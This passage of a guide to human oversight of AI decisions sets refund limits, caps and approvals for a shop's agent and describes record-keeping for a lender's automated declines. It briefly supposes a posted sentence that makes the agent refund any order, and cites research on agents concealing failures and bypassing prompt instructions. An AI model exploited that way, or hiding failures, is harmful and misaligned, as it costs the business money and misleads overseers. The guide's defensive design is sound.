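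The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the first version of Singapore's framework similarly recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent or user. For a shop, the agent's owner should be a person, because a supervising agent can't answer a regulator's questions or be held accountable for the limits. The owner also needs the power to lower those limits and switch the agent off.

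The ICO wants organisations to apply the rules on automated decisions to the whole workflow, because several minor decisions can add up to a significant effect. Human input at one point may not be enough. Suppose the shop's agent can't close accounts, but an employee considers closing one after the agent adds three warning notes. If she closes nearly every such account without checking the notes, the agent has in practice made the decision, much as a credit agency's score can. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) notes that the rules can cover a decision that results from both automated and human decisions.

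The ICO may change its position after reading the responses to its call for evidence, which isn't guidance. Malcolm (2026) says in the ICO blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that guidance is due in spring 2027. But data protection law already applies. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

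### A refund agent

The shop starts with four rules. The agent may look up orders freely and refund up to 50 pounds on its own. It needs an employee's approval for refunds above 50 and up to 500 pounds. It may not close accounts.

These rules mostly protect the shop's money. They don't cover refusals, so the agent could refuse a 400-pound refund alone although it needs permission to pay one. For the customer, the refusal is the more harmful mistake. The shop therefore adds the refusals and the warning notes to its list:

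| Action | What the agent may do | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Act freely, but only for the customer who has logged in | None, as it settles nothing for the customer |
| Refund up to 50 pounds | Pay | 4 |
| Refund above 50 and up to 500 pounds | Propose; an employee must approve | 2 |
| Refund above 500 pounds | Collect the documents; an employee decides | 1 |
| Refuse up to 50 pounds | Refuse, and offer the customer a person | 4 |
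| Refuse more than 50 pounds | Collect the documents; an employee decides | 1 |
| Add a warning note | Propose; an employee must approve | 2 |
| Close an account | Nothing; an employee decides from the order history | 1 |

The agent also needs a time limit for reaching an outcome. If it keeps asking for another photo until the customer gives up, it has refused her refund without recording a refusal. The shop could pass any unresolved case to an employee after two days or three requests for evidence, whichever comes first.

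An agent's limits need system controls as well as written instructions. IMDA recommends in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, that system controls enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a related distinction between access control, which governs what data an agent can reach, and action control, which applies when the agent acts. In the shop's case, the payment system itself must reject a refund of 50.01 pounds unless an employee has approved it.

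Each approval should apply to only one order, amount and recipient. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a 60-pound refund and use it to pay 460 pounds. Before launch, staff should try to break every limit, including by asking the agent to close an account.

### A thousand small refunds

Suppose a customer discovers a sentence that makes the agent refund any order, and posts it online. The agent then pays 1,000 refunds of 40 pounds each, one every three seconds. The shop loses 40,000 pounds in 50 minutes, and no employee has to approve anything because every refund is within the 50-pound limit.

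The shop needs a daily cap on total refunds as well as a limit on each refund. In an ordinary month, its agent receives 2,400 requests for 50 pounds or less, or about 80 a day. Paying them all at an average of 25 pounds would cost 2,000 pounds a day. With a daily cap of 4,000 pounds, the agent would have to stop after 100 of the 40-pound refunds, or five minutes, if it had paid nothing else that day, and the loss would be a tenth of what it would be without the cap.

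A daily cap doesn't stop the agent from splitting one large refund into small ones, such as four payments of 45 pounds for the 180-pound coat. The shop should add up all payments for the same order, so that the second payment takes the total to 90 pounds and needs approval. A monthly limit for each customer would catch someone who makes a small false claim on every order. Replacements and vouchers should count towards all these totals, or the agent could avoid the limits by sending a second 180-pound coat instead of a refund.

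All copies of the agent must share one cap. If the shop runs 20 copies and gives each its own daily limit of 4,000 pounds, they can spend 80,000 pounds a day. The payment system also has to reserve the money before it pays, so that two copies can't both spend the last 40 pounds.

Once the agent reaches the cap, further requests should go to an employee. If the agent refused them, honest customers would lose their refunds because of someone else's fraud. The cap will also sometimes be too low. If requests triple after Christmas, for example, ordinary refunds could reach 6,000 pounds a day, so the owner should raise the cap for those weeks and set a date for lowering it again.

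A spending cap does not limit wrongful refusals. If the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of 40 pounds, customers lose 40,000 pounds and the shop's spending goes down. The shop therefore also needs an alarm for refusals. If the agent normally refuses 8 of 80 small requests a day but has already refused 24 one morning, the system could send all further refusals to staff until somebody finds the cause.

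### Promises the agent can't keep

An agent can commit a company to something without using any tool. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

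In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and said the airline couldn't expect Moffatt to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

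The decision shows why payment limits don't settle who is responsible, although it doesn't bind courts elsewhere and the chatbot only gave advice, without carrying out a transaction. The shop's payment system may block a £300 refund after the agent has told the customer that the money is on its way. IMDA describes a similar conflict between two agents, in which one offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly and another blocks those above a threshold. The customer has no reason to care which agent was right, because they have dealt with only one company.

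The shop can reduce this risk by treating a promise as an action with its own limit. The agent could confirm a refund only after the payment system shows that it has gone through, and use fixed wording until then: "I have asked a colleague to approve this, and you will hear by tomorrow evening." If the agent still promises too much, an employee with access to the whole conversation should decide whether to honour the promise.

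### How well people supervise agents

The shop's approvals are useful only if employees check what they approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can read them, then keeps asking for permission to continue. People stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". People also practise the underlying task less, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens.

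This position paper draws on other research rather than its own experiment, and most of its evidence about agents comes from programming. For example, it cites a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People in the programming experiment described earlier were similarly confident while they missed hidden defects, but neither finding comes from customer service.

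The shop's employee may review requests somewhat differently from a programmer who supervises an agent. The programmer usually wants the agent to finish her own task, so approving quickly benefits her directly. The employee didn't ask for the refund and has less reason to hurry, unless her manager measures how fast she clears the queue. Judging a refund is also simpler than judging whether a thousand lines of code are safe. But she may see hundreds of nearly identical requests in a week, and that repetition encourages routine approval.

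Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how often people approve without checking, and the shop can't work this out from its approval rate. Like the lender, it has to plant errors and look at which records employees open.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise a narrow agent with few tools. The shop's agent is much closer to that kind of agent than to the programming agents in most of the research.

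Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by giving unsupported results or replacing sources they couldn't reach with others. The approval screen should therefore show the order, the price and the courier's photo directly from the shop's records. An employee who sees only the agent's summary can't check whether the photo shows the right doorstep.

### Limits in advance or approval each time

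The shop receives 3,000 refund requests a month, including the 2,400 small ones, and its staff have 150 hours to handle them. If the agent takes six steps per request and staff must approve each step, they have 18,000 approvals to give and 30 seconds for each. Many would be for harmless steps, such as looking up an order. With the limits in the table, the agent settles the small requests on its own, and staff have 15 minutes for each of the 600 larger ones.

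Limits set in advance cost almost nothing per case, and fatigue doesn't affect them. They are a form of anticipatory oversight, since the owner can revise them as results come in. But they work only on features that somebody thought to measure. Suppose a customer asks for a refund because a £35 electric blanket scorched her bed. The amount is well within the limit, so the agent refunds her and ends the conversation, and the shop goes on selling the blanket. An employee who read her message would probably have reported the danger.

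The shop can add a rule that sends staff any conversation that mentions fire or injury. It can also have staff read a random sample of conversations each month to look for problems that no rule covers.

Having an employee approve each action can catch a strange case before the agent acts, but only if the employee recognises it as strange, which is harder when they see one step at a time. An agent may pick the wrong order at its second step and ask for approval at its sixth, when "refund 180 pounds for coat?" looks sensible. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all of it together. For a refund, that unit is the conversation: what the customer wrote, which orders the agent opened, what it has already paid and what it now proposes. The employee must see all of this before the agent pays the refund.

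For refunds, it is better to use limits for the many small payments, require approval for the few large ones, and have employees decide the larger refusals themselves. The 50-pound boundary is a starting point, and the owner could raise it if the monthly sample shows that the agent handles refunds of up to 80 pounds well. That would give staff more time for the rest. She should leave the limit on refusals unchanged until she has separate evidence about those, because an agent that is good at recognising valid claims may still be bad at recognising false ones.

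## Writing the record and keeping it accurate

An outside auditor can't check which automation level the lender chose for each decision, whom it hired as reviewers or how it tests them unless the lender writes this down. Three linked records are enough: a register of decisions, an oversight procedure for each decision, and a log of each case.

| Record | Main fields | Questions an auditor can answer with it |
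|---|---|---|
| Decision register: one entry per decision | Purpose, customers affected, system and version, level, stakes, legal classification, owner, review date | Which decisions does the lender make, how far does it automate each one, and who is responsible? |
| Oversight procedure: one per decision | Which cases go to a person, what the reviewer sees and in what order, her authority, time, training, escalation, what happens when the queue is too long | What should staff have done on a particular date? |
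| Case log: one entry per case | Data used, model version, cut-off, score, recommendation, documents opened, reviewer's answers and reasons, time taken, outcome sent, any challenge | What happened to this customer, and did a person affect it? |

The EDPS expects an organisation to be able to trace every decision to its grounds. Each log entry should therefore include the number of its register entry and the version of the procedure in force that day. Otherwise an auditor in June might judge a refusal from February by rules the lender introduced in April.

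Automatic decisions need log entries too, with the reviewer's fields left blank. The lender should keep old versions of its model for as long as customers can challenge the decisions. If it has deleted the version it used to refuse an applicant, it can't tell her whether she would have got the card without the default on her file.

### An entry for the lender's declines

The table shows a full register entry for the 4,000 proposed declines beside the kind of entry that many organisations would write.

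| Field | Full entry | Vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and purpose | CC-02: refuse a credit card, to avoid lending to people who are unlikely to repay or can't afford the debt | Credit card lending |
| Customers affected | About 4,000 applicants a month; the model has misread the income of agency nurses and self-employed people | Applicants |
| System | Credit model 4.2, in service since March 2025; cut-off score 620 | AI scoring |
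| Level and reason | 2, because no refusal goes out until a reviewer approves it | Human in the loop: yes |
| Stakes | High: a serious loss that the lender can repair by issuing the card | Medium |
| Legal classification | GDPR: significant, and solely automated unless the log shows a proper assessment. AI Act: high-risk | Compliant |
| Referral rule | Every application that scores below 620 goes to a reviewer | (blank) |
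| Reviewer's role and authority | Judges the documents before seeing the recommendation; can correct data, approve a limit of up to 1,000 euros alone and pause the model's recommendations for two hours | Credit team |
| Time and staff | 12 minutes a case on average; 12 reviewers for all card cases | (blank) |
| While the customer waits | No card; the application stays open | (blank) |
| Indicators | Catch rate (at least 60% on errors that the file shows), wrongful overrides, review time, agreement, reversals, refusals without a reviewer's answer (none allowed) | Override rate |
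| Owner | Miriam Vogt, head of credit operations | IT |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, and before any change that affects the entry | Annual |

Most of the vague entry could be true. "Credit card lending" covers both the declines and the 14,000 approvals a month that nobody sees. "Human in the loop: yes" would be equally accurate for the 12-minute review, a team of four with 84 seconds to judge each case, or a manager who reads a sample on Fridays. An IT department can change the software, but it probably can't hire reviewers or decide whom the bank should lend to.

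The vague entry is also very hard to prove wrong. An auditor who finds a refusal that no reviewer approved can show that the full entry is inaccurate, but the refusal doesn't contradict "human in the loop: yes", because a human is still involved somewhere in the process.

The legal classification should include negative conclusions and the reasons for them. For the fraud software, the entry could read "not high-risk under the AI Act, because the credit category excludes fraud detection". If the lender builds its own payslip reader and claims the exemption for preparatory tasks, it must, as the provider, document its assessment that the exemption applies before it puts the tool into service. The authorities can ask to see that assessment.

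### What EU and UK law require on paper

No law prescribes these three records, but several require much of what is in them. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* comes closest to requiring a case log. From 2 December 2027, a high-risk system such as a credit model must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

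The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who verified the results. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record. More detail may come later. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's draft guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, and separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers will follow.

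So a log that records every score and nothing about the reviewer might satisfy Article 12, but it would be useless as evidence of meaningful human involvement. In its draft guidance, the ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved, but it doesn't prescribe a form. The lender can work from the ICO's criteria. Training and authority are the same for every case, so they belong in the procedure. The log needs whatever varies: when the reviewer answered, which documents she opened, what she decided and why.

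Under Article 26, deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law sets a different period (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on deployers*). Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Six months is often too short a time to keep logs. The patient whose blood test Cigna refused to pay for got the refusal reversed seven months after the test, when a six-month log might already have been deleted. American lenders generally have to keep a refused consumer's application, and the information they used to assess it, for 25 months. But the GDPR doesn't allow anyone to keep personal data indefinitely just in case. The lender could base the retention period on how long a refused customer can still complain or sue.

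The duty also covers only logs that the deployer controls. If a supplier calculates the score on its own servers, the lender may have only the result. DLA Piper therefore suggests that buyers ask before signing the contract which logs will be available, whether the buyer can reconstruct how a decision was reached, and whether the system stores overrides and the reasons for them.

### Impact assessments

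Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Aona AI, which sells AI risk software, gives large-scale profiling as an example in its *AI Impact Assessment Template*. Article 35 itself lists systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people when an organisation bases significant decisions on it. Unlike Article 22, it isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the lender needs a DPIA for its declines even if a reviewer properly assesses every one.

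Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the law firm Freshfields, this duty extends to deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it later. It covers the process, how long and how often the system will be used, who is likely to be affected, the possible harms, the human oversight, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority.

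The lender can take most of this from its register and procedures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also lets a deployer refer to its DPIA or copy parts of it instead of writing everything twice. It requires the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire for this purpose. It left Articles 12 and 26 unchanged. Cross-references can go out of date without anyone noticing, so each should name the version of the DPIA it relies on.

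The same regulation lets deployers of high-risk systems use special category data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The lender could use such data to test whether its model or reviewers wrongly refuse people from a minority more often than other applicants. It would have to record why other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and delete the sensitive data once it had corrected the bias. The case log therefore shouldn't store ethnic origin permanently.

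The register should also record the date a system went into service. A lender that relies on the AI Act's exemption for systems already in use will need to show when it started using the model and what it has changed since.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and an independent auditor can certify an organisation against it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance with no certification. Aona AI notes that the ISO standard calls for impact assessments as part of the management system, and that NIST includes identifying impacts in its "Map" function.

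Both documents also cover other parts of the record. ISO's controls include event logs, at least while a system is in use, although an organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. NIST's framework calls for an inventory of AI systems, documented processes for human oversight, and monitoring plans that cover appeals, overrides and changes. Both documents date from 2023, so an organisation should check for later editions before matching its records to numbered clauses.

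A certificate is good evidence that the lender has a system for managing its AI, but it provides very little evidence of whether reviewers notice a misread payslip, because an organisation can document a poor review as thoroughly as a good one.

Aona AI reports that a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027 replaces compulsory impact assessments with transparency duties. The company still calls a documented assessment the best evidence of reasonable conduct. It has a commercial interest in saying so because it promotes templates, but the advice is sensible for anyone who may have to defend a refusal years later.

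### Changes that reopen an entry

The EDPS recommends re-evaluating the oversight procedure and training after every system update. DLA Piper adds retrained models, new data sources and modified workflows as triggers. But an entry can also become wrong without any change to the software, for example when three reviewers leave.

| Change | What may no longer be accurate | What to check |
|---|---|---|
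| New model or supplier update | Version, known errors, training | Run the seeded errors again on the new version |
| Moved threshold | Level, number of cases, legal classification | Trace where cases on each side of the new threshold go |
| Fewer reviewers or more cases | Minutes per case | Divide the available hours by the expected cases |
| New customer group, such as students | Customers affected, stakes, error rates | Have staff decide a sample without the system |
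| Several successful challenges with one cause | Referral rule, permitted level | Search for other customers with the same problem |
| New name or purpose for a bought-in system | Who counts as the provider | Check the legal duties and the supplier's documents |

The last change is easy to overlook because it may come from the marketing department. Data Protection Report explains that an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on another supplier's system. It then takes on the provider's much heavier duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must give the new provider technical documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing.

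The simplest rule for planned changes is that none goes live until the entry's owner has approved an updated entry. In an emergency, such as a wave of fraud, staff may have to change a threshold first and update the entry the next day. Supplier updates need different safeguards because the lender may not know about them. The lender's contract with the supplier should require advance notice, and its software can compare the version number that arrives with each score to the one in the register.

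The word "several" shouldn't be an excuse to wait for more challenges before reopening an entry. Anna Weber's single complaint uncovered 35 applications with the wrong person's file, which gave the lender good reason to reopen the entry that day.

### When 1,000 referrals disappear

Suppose the lender's losses rise, and its risk team raises the cut-off score from 620 to 640 in January. About 1,000 applicants a month score from 620 to 639. The model used to refer them to staff but now declines them.

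The review queue runs on separate software, which still collects only declines below 620. The letter system sends a refusal to everyone the model declines, except for cases held in the queue. As a result, 1,000 people a month receive a refusal that no employee has seen. The register still lists their applications at level 1, where a person decides, but they are now at level 4, which the lender's rules don't allow for refusals.

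If staff used to approve 350 of these applicants each month, after three months 1,050 people have been refused a card they would have received before. All 3,000 refusals are solely automated significant decisions. In the EU the lender needs an exception for each, and it hasn't prepared one because it believes people are making the decisions. It may even be telling applicants in its letters that an employee assessed their application.

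Managers see mostly good news. The reviewers' workload falls from 6,300 cases a month to 5,300, including the 300 random approvals. That frees 200 hours, so the 12 reviewers have almost 15 minutes per case and their catch rate may improve. Seeded errors won't expose the problem, because the lender plants them in the review queue, which these cases never reach.

The lender could catch this on the first day by counting, every day, the refusals it sent without a reviewer's answer in the log. The count leaves out lapsed applications, which have their own register entry. It rises from zero before the change to about 33 on the first day after it.

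Prevention is better because it doesn't depend on somebody reading a report. The letter system could reject any refusal without a reviewer's answer attached. The lender could also store the cut-off in one place, so the model and the queue can't use different numbers.

If three months have already passed, the lender has to stop the letters, tell the applicants how it really made the decision, and have staff assess all 3,000 cases. At 12 minutes each, that takes 600 hours, or more than a month's work for five reviewers.

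### Walking ten cases backwards

Reading the register won't show whether it is accurate. An auditor, or an employee who doesn't work for the entry's owner, can test it by starting with outcomes that customers received:

1. Draw ten refusals at random from last month's letters. A sample from the log would leave out any case that never got an entry.
2. Find each case in the log, and check that the reviewer's answer matches the letter and came before it.
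3. Compare the model version and cut-off in the log with the register entry in force that day.
4. Compare the reviewer's work with the procedure. Did she open the payslip, give her own judgement first and record a fact that supports the outcome?
5. Explain the refusal using only the log. If this requires a phone call to the reviewer, the log lacks something.
6. Ask the owner what would have happened to the case if nobody had opened it, and compare the answer with the level in the register.

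Suppose eight of the ten cases match. In the ninth, the applicant scored 631 and the case has no reviewer's answer, which leads the auditor to discover the changed cut-off. In the tenth, the reviewer approved the refusal after 40 seconds without opening the payslip and gave "income too low" as the reason.

The ninth case shows that the register no longer describes the process, so the lender has to correct both. In the tenth, the records worked as they should and revealed a poor review. The lender should treat that refusal as solely automated, assess it again and find out whether the reviewer was short of time.

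Ten cases are enough to find a common fault but not a rare one. After the threshold change, roughly one refusal in five is automatic, so the chance that ten random refusal letters include at least one automatic refusal is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the fault affected only 1% of letters, the chance of finding it would be less than 10%, so the walk-through can't replace the daily count or the larger samples for measuring error rates. At 45 minutes a case, though, it takes only about a day, and the lender could repeat it every quarter for each high-stakes decision.

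### How much detail is worth keeping

Someone has to keep every field accurate. If the lender has 40 customer decisions and checks each entry for an hour every quarter, the register takes 160 hours a year. Entries three times as long might take 480 hours, and overworked owners would probably start confirming them without reading them, as tired reviewers do with refusals.

A good test for including a field in the record is whether anybody would act differently if it changed. The number of reviewers passes because it determines the minutes available per case, while the programming language probably fails. For a low-stakes decision, such as whether to offer a discount code, the lender could record just the decision, the level of automation, what happens if nobody acts, the owner and the review date.

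Software can fill in facts such as the model version, the cut-off and the number of staff on duty. This keeps them current, but it can also make an entry look up to date when other parts of it are wrong. After the threshold change, an automatic update would have replaced 620 with 640 and left the wrong level beside it. Any such update should therefore alert the owner, who has to confirm that the rest of the entry is still accurate.

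Adding detail to the case log takes reviewers' time, so the lender should have the system record times and opened documents automatically and ask reviewers to type only their reasons.

A log that automatically records whether a reviewer read the payslip also monitors an employee at work. Reviewers have data protection rights too, and in Germany a works council generally has a say in software that can monitor staff performance. Monitoring can also make the log less reliable as evidence, because it may discourage overrides, as in the Polish job centres, and a reviewer who knows that her manager ranks people by minutes per case may leave files open while doing something else.

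The lender can keep its proof of human review without recording reviewers' screens or keystrokes. The EDPS suggests measuring operators' average reaction time, which a team can report without showing managers how each person spent the day. The log can identify reviewers by a code, with the key held outside their management line and used only for a challenge, an audit or training.

The lender can also keep some details longer than others. It could delete exact click times after the quarter's tests, but keep the list of documents the reviewer opened, the total minutes she spent and her reasons for as long as the customer can challenge the refusal. If a refused applicant sues two years later, the lender can still show what the reviewer looked at and why she agreed.
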